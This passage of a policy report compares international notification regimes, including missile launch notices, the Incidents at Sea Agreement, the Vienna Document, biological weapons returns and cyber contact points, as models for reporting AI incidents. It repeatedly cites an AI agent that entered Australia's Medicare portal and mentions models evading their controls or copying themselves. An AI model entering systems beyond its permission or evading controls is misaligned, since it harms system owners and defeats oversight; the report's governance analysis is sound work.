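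A body that receives notifications about AI could also accept reports from victims, independent testers and foreign security agencies, and give the developer's government 24 hours to respond. Outside reports would still be scarcer than in health, because a sick traveller goes to hospital in whatever country the illness begins, while the owner of a breached server may not notice the breach.

States and companies that report incidents need some protection. Under the health regulations, WHO may pass a state's notification to other governments only in certain circumstances, such as when the disease has spread internationally. An AI version could similarly limit the sharing of technical details. Promising not to restrict a reporting developer's products would go too far, since blocking a dangerous AI agent may be the quickest way to protect people. Governments could instead agree to restrict only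 the system involved, explain their restrictions, and treat developers that conceal incidents more severely than those that report them. GovAI's proposed safe harbour would protect a company from legal risk at home but not from losing foreign customers.

AI most lacks an international body that states trust to receive reports. WHO has staff on call, experts who can assess a report, and a Director-General who can declare an emergency even if the affected state objects. An AI equivalent that received full accounts of incidents would hold details of software weaknesses and model capabilities that spies and criminals would want, and the United States and China would both have to accept it. The United States left WHO, although much less of the information WHO handles is secret. An AI body could start by relaying short alerts that omit sensitive details. It would then have less to leak, but it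 could not check whether a government's account was true.

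## Missile launches, encounters at sea and military exercises

Governments plan their missile tests and tank exercises, whereas a reactor accident or an outbreak usually surprises the government that has to report it. The danger with a test or exercise is that a rival mistakes it for the start of an attack. During the Cold War, states agreed to give notice of launches and exercises and to follow rules when their warships met. The launch notices between Washington and Moscow have outlasted nearly all their other arms agreements. The rules on exercises in Europe failed in early 2022, when Russia massed an army around Ukraine and did not explain why.

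### Notice of missile launches

*Mitigating Miscalculation* (Alberque, Pomper and colleagues, 2026) traces launch notices to a 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each side must tell the other in advance about any planned missile launch that will leave its own territory in the direction of the other country, so a Soviet test missile that landed on the Kamchatka peninsula, inside the Soviet Union, needed no notice.

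The 1971 agreement also requires a government to immediately report any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to a nuclear detonation and a risk of war, and to try to disarm or destroy the weapon. A government must also report signs of interference with its missile warning systems if the interference could create a risk of war. The reporting government may be the victim of the interference, and its report gives the other side a chance to deny involvement before anyone reacts.

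A second agreement, signed in 1988, covers every launch of an intercontinental ballistic missile or a submarine-launched ballistic missile, whatever its direction. According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, a government must give at least 24 hours' notice of the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact. The two governments exchange these messages through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, which they agreed to set up in 1987.

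If the United States plans to fire a missile from California towards the Marshall Islands on 10 March, it must send notice by 9 March, and the notice stays valid until the end of 13 March. The United States need not send another notice if bad weather delays the test until 12 March or the air force cancels it. For a launch from a submarine, the notice gives only a general area of ocean, which keeps the submarine's exact position secret.

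Other states have adopted similar rules, which differ in the launches they cover and how much warning they require.

| Arrangement | Launches covered | Deadline | Content of the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-Soviet accidents agreement, 1971 | Launches beyond national territory towards the other party | In advance, with no number of hours | Not specified in detail |
| US-Soviet launch agreement, 1988 | All intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | At least 24 hours | Date, launch area, impact area |
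| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and rockets that launch satellites | None in hours | General class of missile or rocket, launch window, launch area, planned direction |
| India-Pakistan agreement, 2005 | Surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | At least 72 hours before a five-day window | The planned test, with separate warnings to pilots and shipping |

The Hague Code is a political commitment open to all states. Alberque and colleagues give its membership as 145 states in one place and 154 in another. China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel are not members. Members must also make an annual declaration about their missile and space launch programmes, including the number of launches in the previous year. The Code does not cover cruise missiles, which fly under power like aircraft.

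Its two most important members were slow to follow it. The United States held back its notices while it waited for a separate system with Russia that never started. Russia sent notices from 2004 but stopped in 2008, complaining that the United States was not complying. In 2010 the United States decided to begin sending notices, partly to encourage Russia to resume, as The Moscow Times' *US Agrees to Announce Missile Launches* reported. Members keep the notices confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how many launches go unannounced.

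### After New START

New START, the last treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear warheads and launchers, expired on 5 February 2026. It had also required inspections and data exchanges, which Russia stopped in 2023. The US State Department says the 1988 launch agreement remains in force independently of New START. The *Agreement on Reciprocal Advance Notification of Major Strategic Exercises* (1990) also remains in force, and requires each side to give 14 days' notice of one major exercise with heavy bombers every year.

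Russia said in October 2023 that it was still sending launch notices. In November 2024 it warned the United States before firing a new missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. American officials called the Oreshnik an intermediate-range missile, so the 1988 agreement probably did not require that warning. Alberque and colleagues infer that both sides have kept to the agreement since New START expired, because neither has accused the other of a breach. The lack of accusations is fairly weak evidence, since governments keep most of the information secret, but an unannounced launch would be hard to miss.

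The launch agreement has probably lasted because it requires each side to give up so little. American and Russian satellites detect a large missile within moments of launch, so the notice reveals only the timing and target area of an event the rival would see anyway. The recipient can check the notice against its own sensor data.

More ambitious plans failed. In 2000 the two governments agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where American and Russian officers would share warning data around the clock. They also planned to cover shorter-range missiles and exchange reports within 48 hours of each launch. The centre never opened, because the governments disagreed over missile defence, funding, taxes and liability. Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements between two states last longer than broad and intrusive ones.

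China has a launch notification agreement with Russia, signed in 2009, but has refused one with the United States, citing concerns about operational security and intelligence gathering. Yet it notified the United States and other countries before it tested an intercontinental missile over the Pacific in 2024. A government that rejects a general duty to notify may therefore still give notice of an event it expects others to see.

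### When a warning fails to arrive

In January 1995 Russian officers briefly mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile fired from a submarine. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the notice had not reached the Russian radar crews. The warning to Australia about the Medicare intrusion was similarly delayed in a public inbox. A sender can fully meet its duty to notify without the notice reaching the person who has to interpret the event.

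The accident most similar to an AI agent escaping happened on 9 March 2022, when India launched a BrahMos cruise missile by mistake. The missile flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace before it crashed. India did not use its hotlines to warn Pakistan and admitted the error only two days later. The two countries' agreement on missile tests did not apply, since it covers only planned tests and excludes cruise missiles. A 2007 agreement covers accidents with nuclear weapons, but the missile was unarmed.

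India knew that one of its weapons was out of control, knew roughly where it was going and had working telephone lines to the country at risk. But it had no clear duty to use them for this kind of accident, and it had reason to be embarrassed. Drafters of an AI agreement should therefore not limit the duty to warn to a list of especially dangerous systems, because a state that has lost control of a harmless system cannot assume that its neighbour will know it is harmless.

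### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

The US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulates how crews behave when they meet, often without warning. As the Soviet navy grew in the 1960s, its ships and aircraft began to harass American vessels, and American crews did the same. Ships shouldered each other aside, and crews shone searchlights at each other's bridges to blind the officers steering. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed after flying dangerously low past the American aircraft carrier Essex off Norway. Formal talks began in October 1971 and produced the agreement within seven months.

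Under the agreement, a ship watching another country's vessels must stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Crews must not simulate attacks by pointing guns, missile launchers or torpedo tubes at a passing ship, or shine searchlights at its bridge. Pilots must approach ships cautiously and must not practise attacks on them. The two governments extended some of this protection to non-military ships in 1973.

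Under it, ships also use standard flags and lights, plus extra signals agreed by the two navies, to announce, for example, that submarines are exercising nearby. Before an activity that could endanger ships or aircraft, such as gunnery practice, a navy must normally warn pilots and mariners three to five days in advance. The warning marks out the area to avoid, but the navy need not disclose what will happen there.

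After a collision or dangerous encounter, the two navies exchange information through their attachés in Washington and Moscow. Their delegations also meet annually to review incidents. According to Alberque and colleagues, these meetings have taken place every year except 1994, 2004 and 2014, and the agreement has survived partly because the navies run it themselves, at some distance from politics. An admiral can complain to another admiral about a particular captain without first making it a diplomatic dispute.

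Historians often cite a fall in serious incidents from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by the mid-1970s. These are American figures, and the fall coincided with an easing of tension between the superpowers, so the agreement cannot be credited with all of it. Incidents also continued. In 1988 Soviet warships deliberately bumped two American ships in the Black Sea, in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its own. In April 2016 Russian jets flew simulated attack passes very close to the American destroyer Donald Cook in the Baltic.

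The agreement probably helped, because it gave both navies a shared standard for judging an encounter. Before 1972 an American captain could only complain that a Soviet ship had behaved aggressively. Afterwards he could name the rule it had broken, and his evidence was usually film or photographs taken from his own ship. But the rules restrain only a navy that wants to avoid a clash. A government that wants to intimidate can order its pilots to ignore them, as Russia seems to have done in 2016.

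### Exercises under the Vienna Document

Under the Helsinki conference's rule, states should give 21 days' notice of large manoeuvres. A conference in Stockholm in 1986 replaced this rule with stricter commitments, and states agreed the first Vienna Document in 1990. The current version, the OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011* (2011), applies to 57 states, although for Russia it covers only the territory west of the Urals. The OSCE describes the commitments as politically binding.

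A government must give notice 42 days or more before an exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles, or 250 artillery pieces with a calibre of 100 millimetres or more. Only land forces in the same activity under a single operational command count towards these totals. The threshold for landings from the sea or the air is 3,000 troops. The notice must describe the purpose, dates, area and forces involved.

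The host must also invite observers from all the other states to larger exercises, meaning those with at least 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured vehicles or 250 artillery pieces. States exchange data on their forces every year, and a state may inspect an area where it suspects an unannounced exercise. The host must answer an inspection request within 24 hours but need not accept more than three inspections a year.

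The Vienna Document makes an exception for drills that a government holds without telling its own troops in advance, to test whether they are ready to fight. If such a drill reaches the notification level, the government must give notice when the troops begin, instead of 42 days before. It has to invite observers only if the drill lasts more than 72 hours and meets the size threshold for observation.

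### A Russian drill in March 2015

On 16 March 2015 President Putin ordered a surprise readiness drill for Russia's Northern Fleet and other units. *Russia Notified OSCE of Snap Combat Readiness Drills* (2015), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, gives the defence ministry's count of the forces. That count compares with the Vienna Document as follows.

| Category | Russian count | Level for notice | Level for observers |
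|---|---|---|---|
| Troops | 8,700 | 9,000 | 13,000 |
| Tanks | about 40 | 250 | 300 |
| Armoured vehicles | 400 | 500 | 500 |
| Artillery of at least 100 mm | 100 | 250 | 250 |

On these figures the drill stayed below every threshold, and the deputy defence minister, Anatoly Antonov, said Russia had informed other states as a gesture of goodwill. With 300 more soldiers, Russia would have had to give notice, but because this was a surprise drill, it could have waited until the drill started. With 14,000 soldiers, it would also have had to invite observers, but only from the fourth day.

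Russia's defence minister had said about 38,000 military personnel were taking part. The difference may come from what the document counts. Sailors do not count as land forces, and a government can place parts of a large drill under separate commands, which turns one notifiable exercise into several smaller ones. Russia and Belarus reported 12,700 troops in their 2017 Zapad exercise, just under the level that requires inviting observers, and several Western governments suspected the true total was far higher.

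Rules based on troop numbers encourage governments to stay just below the threshold. Inspections under the Vienna Document partly correct for this, but four inspectors with 48 hours on the ground cannot count the soldiers in an exercise spread over thousands of kilometres. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian research institute, has suggested more openness about surprise readiness checks.

### Ukraine's requests in 2021 and 2022

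The document also has a procedure without a numerical threshold. It covers unusual, unscheduled and militarily significant troop activity outside normal peacetime locations. A state worried about such activity by another state can ask for an explanation, and the other state must answer within 48 hours. If the answer does not satisfy it, the first state can call a meeting between the two governments, which must take place within another 48 hours, and can then bring the matter to all the participating states.

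Ukraine used the procedure in April 2021, when Russia moved large forces towards the Ukrainian border and into occupied Crimea. Russia said the movements were readiness checks and did not attend the meeting Ukraine requested. On 22 April Russia's defence minister announced that the troops would return to their bases, but Western officials reported that much of the heavy equipment stayed behind.

Russia assembled a larger force the following winter. It turned down a Lithuanian request for an inspection near the Belarusian and Ukrainian borders, citing the pandemic. In February 2022 Russian troops were in Belarus for a joint exercise, Allied Resolve. Russian officials denied reports that the exercise exceeded the Vienna Document's limits, according to The National Interest's *Russia Claims Its Military Drills Don't Violate the Vienna Document*. The Baltic states asked Belarus for an explanation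 on 10 February, and Belarus replied.

The online encyclopedia article *Vienna Document* recounts that Ukraine asked Russia for an explanation on 11 February. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours allowed, and on 13 February Ukraine called for a meeting. At a session in Vienna on 18 February, the American ambassador to the OSCE estimated that Russia had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and around Ukraine, many times the number at which exercises require observers. Russia invaded on 24 February, partly from Belarus.

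Ukraine learned nothing from the procedure that satellite images and American intelligence had not already shown. The procedure did give Ukraine a formal way to ask Russia about its troop movements, and Russia's silence became further evidence of its intentions. But a state that plans an attack gains nothing by explaining its troop movements, and the Vienna Document has no penalty for failing to answer. The procedure is better suited to cases where a government has alarmed its neighbours without meaning to.

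The Vienna Document formally remains in force, but Russia stopped sending its annual military data in 2023. Other states continue to apply the document among themselves. The OSCE says states should reissue it at least every five years, but they have not done so since 2011. According to a later copy of the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*, Western negotiators tried to strengthen the rules in 2016 and 2018, while Russia preferred to keep the existing text and a few later additions.

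The document had been more useful earlier in the conflict. By October 2014, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification visits to Ukraine, and 11 states, including Ukraine, had taken part in five visits to Russia. But inspectors could not enter the parts of Ukraine outside the government's control, where they most needed to look.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous weapons

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, American defence scholars, proposed a modern version of the 1972 naval agreement in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They worry about drones, ships and aircraft that operate without constant human control in disputed areas. A human commander ordered to "defend our territory, but don't start a war" can use judgement, but an autonomous vessel follows its programming even when the situation has changed.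 The other side may not know whether anyone intended the vessel's actions.

A proposed "international autonomous incidents agreement" would set rules of behaviour for autonomous systems, mainly at sea and in the air. Governments could also share information about deployments in disputed areas, and their armed forces could consult each other after an incident, possibly through a hotline. The agreement would not have to be legally binding, but states would need to write the rules down so that each knew what to expect.

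The strongest argument for the proposal is that states can verify compliance by observing how a foreign drone behaves, even though they cannot inspect its software. If a rule requires an autonomous ship to keep a certain distance and not fire first, a radar track or video can show whether it complied. The 1972 agreement works the same way, because navies judge a captain by what his ship does and do not need to read his orders.

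Horowitz and Scharre prefer rules that a state would hurt itself by breaking. A government could announce, for example, that its autonomous ships will never fire first but will return fire. If every government adopted and followed this rule, no autonomous ship would start a fight. But a faulty sensor could mistake a flare or a collision for an attack, and a ship obeying the rule could then open fire. Two such ships would keep shooting at each other.

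They also suggest that militaries mark autonomous systems with lights, paint or radio signals, and keep them out of agreed areas such as demilitarised zones. They acknowledge problems with both ideas. Markings are useful only if states have reason to use them truthfully, and even truthful markings could mislead, because people often misunderstand how autonomous systems work. Governments may refuse to keep systems out of disputed waters, since staying away could look like giving up their claims.

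Before the First World War, the law required warships to warn merchant ships and protect their crews. Submarines could not do this without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, so the rules broke down. An agreement on autonomous systems could fail in the same way if obeying it made the systems easy to destroy. The United States and China have agreements on encounters at sea and in the air, including a consultative agreement of 1998, but dangerous encounters have continued.

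The naval rules rely on seamanship, and the 1972 agreement does not set a minimum distance in metres. A program needs a number, or at least a test that engineers can turn into one, so negotiators would have to settle details that admirals in 1972 could leave to their captains. The proposal does not fully address this difference. However, a navy could fix a fault in every vessel at once with a software update, whereas in 1972 it had to retrain its crews.

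Annual reviews would also need different evidence for autonomous ships. Officers can explain why they turned left, but reviewers of an autonomous ship would need records of what its sensors detected and what its software decided. No navy will hand over full records, since they would show a rival how to deceive the ship. Reviews could begin with the ship's position, speed and signals, most of which the other side has already seen. The navies could then agree on whether a rule was broken without agreeing on why.

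### The Vienna Document as a source for military AI

Miotto (2025) observes in *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* that states will not open their military software to rivals. Methods for testing such software are also unreliable, so even an inspector with full access might not learn much. He therefore proposes measures for the hardware and how states use it. If a country sends AI-guided drones to patrol its border, its neighbour probably cares more about why they are there than about how well they navigate.

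Miotto selects three parts of the Vienna Document. Under the chapter on defence planning, states already exchange information on budgets, research and major purchases, and they could voluntarily add their spending on military AI and any new doctrine for using it. Under the chapter on contacts, a state that deploys a new type of major weapon must demonstrate it to the others, and it could also demonstrate a self-driving armoured vehicle without revealing the software. The chapter on risk reduction requires a state to explain hazardous military incidents, and Miotto would apply it to incidents that involve AI.

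His example is an AI-powered drone whose navigation fails and takes it into a rival's airspace. The state that owns the drone would use its existing point of contact to explain the fault before the rival treated the flight as hostile. States could then record the place, the type of weapon and the type of failure in a shared database. The OSCE already runs a secure communications network that could carry the messages.

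Ukraine used the same risk reduction chapter in 2021 and 2022, but Miotto draws on a different procedure in it. Ukraine wanted an explanation from a state that preferred not to give one, whereas the owner of a stray drone usually wants to calm its neighbour. The BrahMos accident shows that a government may hesitate even then. An obligation to notify by a deadline would at least give the officials on duty a reason to call before their superiors have agreed on a public explanation.

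Miotto's proposal leaves out the observation of exercises because he expects governments to find it too intrusive. He concedes that states are unlikely to update the Vienna Document soon, so he recommends voluntary measures that states outside Europe could also copy. The proposal covers only the kinds of equipment the document lists, such as tanks and combat aircraft, and excludes warships and nuclear command systems. The UN's discussions of military AI are broader.

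The demonstrations are probably the least useful part. Governments like to show off new weapons, and a successful display on a test range is weak evidence of how a weapon will perform in fog or under jamming. The Vienna Document requires a demonstration when a state introduces a new type of weapon. That made sense when a new type meant a new machine, but engineers can now change a vehicle's behaviour with an update a week after the demonstration.

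### What would a threshold for AI count?

The Vienna Document can set a threshold of 250 tanks because tanks are distinct objects that take months to build and show up in photographs, and their number roughly indicates an army's ability to attack. Software has none of these qualities. An army can install the same program in one vehicle or a thousand, and the number of copies does not show what they can do.

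States could count the vehicles that carry autonomous software, but they would first have to agree on how much autonomy qualifies. Many vehicles switch between remote control and self-steering during a mission, so two governments could honestly count the same fleet and reach very different totals.

Autonomous weapons also weaken the existing thresholds. An exercise with 3,000 soldiers and several thousand small drones could threaten a neighbour more than one with 9,000 soldiers, yet it might need no notice, because the document's main thresholds cover troops and heavy equipment. States could add a threshold for uncrewed vehicles and aircraft, whether autonomous or not. Inspectors could count these machines without examining their software, though small ones are easy to hide.

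The 1988 launch agreement avoids the problem because it requires notice of every launch in the listed classes, with no minimum number. An AI rule could similarly cover every instance of a defined activity, such as deploying an armed autonomous vessel in disputed waters that the parties have agreed on. For AI agents that work on computer networks, the activity could be a test in which an agent may attack systems on the open internet.

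The contents of a launch notice translate quite well to a test of AI agents. A government could give the date, the network addresses the agents will work from and the addresses they may enter, which roughly correspond to a missile's impact area. The notice could be valid for a few days. If agents then appeared on a computer outside the permitted list, its owner would at least have an address to check against the notice and an office to call. Notice of the June 2026 test would not have prevented the Medicare intrusion, but it might have let investigators identify the source much sooner.

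Missile launches are an imperfect comparison for agent tests because, like nuclear accidents, they are easier to detect. An unannounced agent test may go unnoticed, so a rival would learn more about the sender from honest notices than it could have learned alone. Criminals or spies who took over the listed addresses could also disguise an attack as an announced test.

Governments would therefore be more likely to agree to give notice of AI activity that others can already see, such as autonomous ships and aircraft near a rival's forces. The Vienna Document's question procedure suits hidden activity better than a numerical threshold does. A country that finds suspicious agents in its networks could ask the state it suspects to explain them within 48 hours, without having to show that the agents reached a certain number. To give a useful answer, that state would need to be able to question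 its own companies.

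## Voluntary exchanges on biology and cyber incidents

A fermenter that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a program that tests a network for weaknesses can also exploit them. Civilians own most of the laboratories and networks concerned, and an inspector often cannot tell a harmless use from a harmful one. The same is true of AI. In biology and cybersecurity, states have mostly settled for voluntary exchanges. Governments fill in a yearly form about biology, and they name officials whom other governments can call about a cyber incident.

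### The yearly biological return

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It has 190 states parties, including Comoros and Kiribati, which joined in 2025, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. States may keep dangerous microbes for protective or other peaceful purposes, in quantities that those purposes justify. Whether a laboratory is legal therefore depends on its government's intentions, which the convention provides no inspectors to check.

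In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The United States suspected a leak from a military laboratory and asked for an explanation, and the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. Suspicions of this kind led the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention to agree in 1986 on a yearly exchange of information, which they extended in 1991 and revised in 2011. Each government should report on the previous year by 15 April.

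| Form | What it asks about | What the answer leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A | Laboratories with the highest level of containment, and programmes for defence against biological weapons | Most civilian work at lower levels of containment |
| B | Outbreaks that depart from the normal pattern of disease | The true cause, if the government misreports it |
| C | Policy on publishing biological research | Research that stays secret |
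| E | Laws that put the convention into effect | Whether officials enforce them |
| F | Offensive and defensive programmes since 1946 | Any programme the government denies |
| G | Factories that make vaccines for people | What else the equipment could produce |

A country with one high-containment laboratory and a small army vaccine programme would report the laboratory's location, size and sources of funding, and the programme's aims, budget and staff. A neighbour could compare this annual return with the previous year's. If satellite photographs showed a new laboratory that the return left out, the neighbour could ask about it.

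Since the exchange of confidence-building measures (CBMs) under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) began in 1987, fewer than half of the parties have filed a return in most years, although the share rose to about half in the early 2020s. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *CBM Report Submissions* web page lists the states that have filed, but the public can open a return only if the government has consented. In the 2010s, only a few dozen governments a year consented.

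The quality of the returns is also in doubt. *BWC confidence-building measures*, by Shearer, Potter and colleagues, lists low participation, concerns about completeness and accuracy, and a shortage of analysis. The support unit, a small office in Geneva, collects the returns but has no mandate to judge them. A missing return is also hard to interpret, because the government may have something to hide, or its health ministry may have too few staff and no laboratory worth declaring.

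### Why a complete return would still not show compliance

The Soviet Union began filing annual declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention in 1987, while it was running the largest secret biological weapons programme in history. Nobody had the right to check its declarations. In 1992 Russia used Form F, which covers past weapons programmes, to admit that offensive work had continued until that year. The United States has complained ever since that Russia's declarations do not show what became of the old programme.

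Even an honest return would not establish whether a state is complying with the convention, because it describes buildings, budgets and laws, while compliance depends on purpose. An army growing a small amount of a pathogen to test a vaccine uses the same strains and equipment as one preparing a weapon. The returns are more useful for raising questions than for answering them, and a government that lies has to keep its story consistent from year to year.

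A state that is not satisfied can call a formal meeting of the parties. Cuba did so in 1997, accusing the United States of spreading a crop pest from an aircraft, and Russia did so in 2022 over American support for laboratories in Ukraine. The parties did not agree on a finding at either meeting. After the 2022 meeting, the UN Security Council rejected Russia's proposal for an investigation.

From 1995, governments negotiated a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention with compulsory declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying that it would not catch cheats and could expose military and commercial secrets. AI developers would raise both objections to inspections of their laboratories.

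In 2022 the parties to the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) set up a working group on seven topics, including transparency and verification, according to CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025). Its mandate, quoted by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2026), includes "possible legally binding measures". The group debated the yearly returns in August 2025, and its chair submitted a *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) for the session that December. In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would develop an AI system to verify the convention. Software might find discrepancies in published research or trade records, but it could not inspect a locked laboratory. The convention, which faces a "defining test" according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working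 to Keep Up* (2026), still has no verification system.

### Norms on reporting and assistance in cyberspace

Cyber security has no counterpart to the Biological Weapons Convention. In 2015 a group of government experts at the UN agreed on 11 voluntary norms, and two of them concern assistance and reporting:

- States should respond to appropriate requests for help from a state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to reduce malicious activity that comes from their own territory and targets such infrastructure.
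- They should encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly, and share information on remedies.

The norm on assistance applies only after a request, so it can't help a victim that doesn't know about the incident. In June 2026, Services Australia did not know that an AI agent had entered its Medicare portal. The norm on vulnerabilities fits that case better, since OpenAI did not report a weakness in a foreign government's server for weeks. But that norm calls for governments to encourage reporting, and it sets no deadline.

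The UN experts' report also recommended confidence-building measures, including policy and technical contact points, a directory of those contacts, procedures for consultation, and national scales for classifying incidents by seriousness. The contact points have become the most widely used of these.

### The contact network in Europe

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted its first cyber measures in 2013 and now has 16. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) reports that only about 60 per cent of its states had named a contact point by 2015, and that all but one have now done so. Most name a technical contact in a computer emergency team and a policy contact in the foreign ministry.

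The secretariat tests the network twice a year. The simpler test gives contacts 24 hours to confirm their details, and the harder one gives them 48 hours to respond to a fictional cross-border incident. Pleil describes the response rate as good overall, but the secretariat anonymizes its reports, so outsiders cannot see which governments fail.

Nobody keeps a record of real use of the network, but three governments have described how they used it. Kazakhstan asked another state for information during an incident. The Czech Republic warned the other members about attacks on hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic. Germany has sent information on major incidents since May 2022, including the 2023 attack on Südwestfalen-IT, a company that runs computer systems for local governments. These accounts come from governments that wanted to promote the network, and none involves a crisis between hostile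 states.

Under a separate OSCE measure, a state that suspects another of an attack may ask for consultations before accusing it publicly. Germany and Switzerland led the work on a procedure for these consultations, and officials practised it in 2024 and 2025. No government has yet used it in a real case. In 2022 Russia ignored the Vienna Document's procedure for questions about troops, which suggests that the consultation procedure would work best between governments that both want to avoid escalation.

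OSCE states also could not agree on vocabulary. In 2013 they promised to work towards a common glossary. Serbia led an effort that collected more than 2,000 national terms and definitions, but the project then dropped the aim of common definitions because the disagreements were political. Governments that want a shared definition of an AI incident may face the same difficulty. The contact network works without a glossary because officials can describe what happened without assigning it to a legal category.

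### The UN directory and its disputes

The UN opened its own directory in May 2024, mainly for states with no regional network or no contacts outside their region. Pleil counts 92 states in it at launch and about 120 by mid-2025. Russia put the number at 125 in July 2026, according to the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, an automatic transcript.

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs tests the directory twice a year by sending a message that every contact should acknowledge within 48 hours. In 2024 only 60 to 70 per cent did, which is a poor sign for how contacts would respond in a real incident. Before the directory opened, UNIDIR (2023) had recommended such tests and regular requests for updated contact details.

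An official calls or emails the other country's contact in the directory, describes the incident and its urgency, asks for information and proposes a channel for further messages. The recipient answers at once or estimates when they will answer. The directory stores no messages, and neither government may pass on what it learns without the other's consent. States have discussed a standard template but have not agreed on one.

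Governments already accuse each other of misusing the directory. At the July 2026 meeting, Russia said that some states had listed contacts who could not handle requests, and that some governments ignored its requests for political reasons. Germany said that a state it did not name kept sending identical requests after Germany's cyber security agency had answered and referred it to another authority. Outsiders cannot check either complaint because the messages are private. China and the United States reached a similar impasse over unanswered emails about Starlink.

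The Dominican Republic gave the most sceptical account of confidence-building measures. Its delegate said that direct technical help between governments had been the key to responding to a ransomware crisis in the region, in which criminals locked victims' data and demanded payment. In the delegate's view, confidence-building measures prepare the ground for such help but are not tools for responding in real time. Tonga's experience is consistent with this. After an attack on its health system in 2025, it received rapid help from partners it already knew, and later named those responsible jointly with Australia and New Zealand.

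The working group that created the directory ended in July 2025. Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, writes that its final report, adopted by consensus on 11 July, gave the UN its first permanent body on international cyber security, the Global Mechanism. The Mechanism held its first substantive session from 20 to 24 July 2026, and its thematic groups are due to meet in December. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* observes that it has inherited both the norms and the disagreements of the earlier process. In July, Cuba called for binding rules, while Germany opposed any measure that came close to an obligation.

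### A form in April or a call at night

A yearly return asks every party the same questions, whether or not anything has happened or anyone suspects a problem. Governments can prepare their answers without hurry, and readers can follow one country over decades. But a yearly return is too slow to help during an emergency such as a cyberattack on a hospital, when governments need a contact point instead.

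A call during an incident can prevent harm, and it goes to the people who need it. But it happens only if somebody decides to make it, and its content depends on what the caller knows and wants to share. Nobody can count the calls that a government should have made but didn't, whereas every party can see when a biological return is missing because each one is due on a known date.

If a government has never described its AI laws, agencies and developers to others, foreign officials may have to work these out during an emergency. A short yearly return could supply that background. It could also list the year's serious incidents, as Form B does for unusual outbreaks. Like the biological return, it would not show whether a government was telling the truth.

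### Notice of an attack by an AI agent

Cyber contact points could already receive notice of an attack by an AI agent. An intrusion into a government server is a cyber incident whether a person or a program carried it out, and the UN procedure does not require the caller to know which. At the Mechanism's organisational session in March 2026, delegates raised AI alongside ransomware as an emerging threat, according to Digital Watch's *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*.

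If OpenAI had told the American government about the Medicare intrusion on the day its security team recorded it, an American official could have called an Australian counterpart at once. Two close allies would hardly need the UN directory. The directory would matter more if the agent had entered a server in a country without such ties to Washington. In its statement to the Mechanism, the European Union also described the directory as most valuable where governments have no other contact.

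The directory lists only governments, so OpenAI could not have used it itself. The procedure is also written for a state that has found a problem and is asking about it, whereas the caller reporting an escaped agent may know more than the victim. The same steps would work, but the template should have room for a plain warning that an agent has entered certain computers and for advice on how to respond.

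An officer who receives the call would also need facts that ordinary cyber reports do not cover, such as whether the agent is still running, who can stop it, whether it copied itself or left instructions for other agents, and what it was trying to do. The developer's records may contain these facts, while the victim's server shows only the commands it received. A template could include the agent's network addresses and the times of its activity, which the victim can compare with its own logs.

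A harder problem is that a government could use a notice as an alibi. If its hackers were caught, it might claim that a company's AI agent had acted on its own. The contact point could not test this claim, and the developer's records would come from the country under suspicion. The victim could still compare those records with its own logs. A notice sent before the victim detected anything would also deserve more trust than one sent after an accusation, so an honest government would have a practical reason to send it early.

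### Incidents that are not cyber attacks

Computer emergency teams would be the wrong recipients for reports of other AI incidents. A chatbot might give someone working instructions for producing a pathogen. A faulty update might cause an AI system used in hospitals across several countries to recommend the wrong doses. A developer might discover in a closed test that its model had evaded its controls, without accessing any outside computer. None of these incidents involves breaking into a network, and the teams' staff are not trained to assess the danger.

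The UN and OSCE measures are probably worded broadly enough to cover AI, since they refer to the "use" of information and communication technologies. But the scales that governments use to rank cyber incidents mostly measure damage to networks and the services that depend on them, so an incident in which a model helped design a pathogen could rank very low until people fell ill.

The theft of a model's weights is an intermediate case, because a cyber contact would recognise it as an intrusion, but the danger falls on people other than the developer that was robbed. A cyber officer would normally help the company to secure its network, but other governments would need to know what the stolen model can do. Only the developer and the few agencies that have tested the model could tell them.

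Governments could add an AI contact to each state's entry in the existing directories, next to the technical and diplomatic contacts. The United States, China and Australia all belong to the ASEAN Regional Forum, an Asia-Pacific security forum that has its own list of contacts, so they could begin there without waiting for consensus among all UN members. The AI contact would need authority to question domestic developers and a way to reach health, financial and military officials quickly.

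Small states would gain least from another list of contacts. Vanuatu told the July meeting that the same few officials often run all its channels for cyber incidents, cybercrime and regional cooperation. Such a state would probably name one of those officials as its AI contact. That person could pass a warning to the right ministry, but would need help from abroad to judge how serious it was.

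## AI reporting rules now in force and what crosses borders

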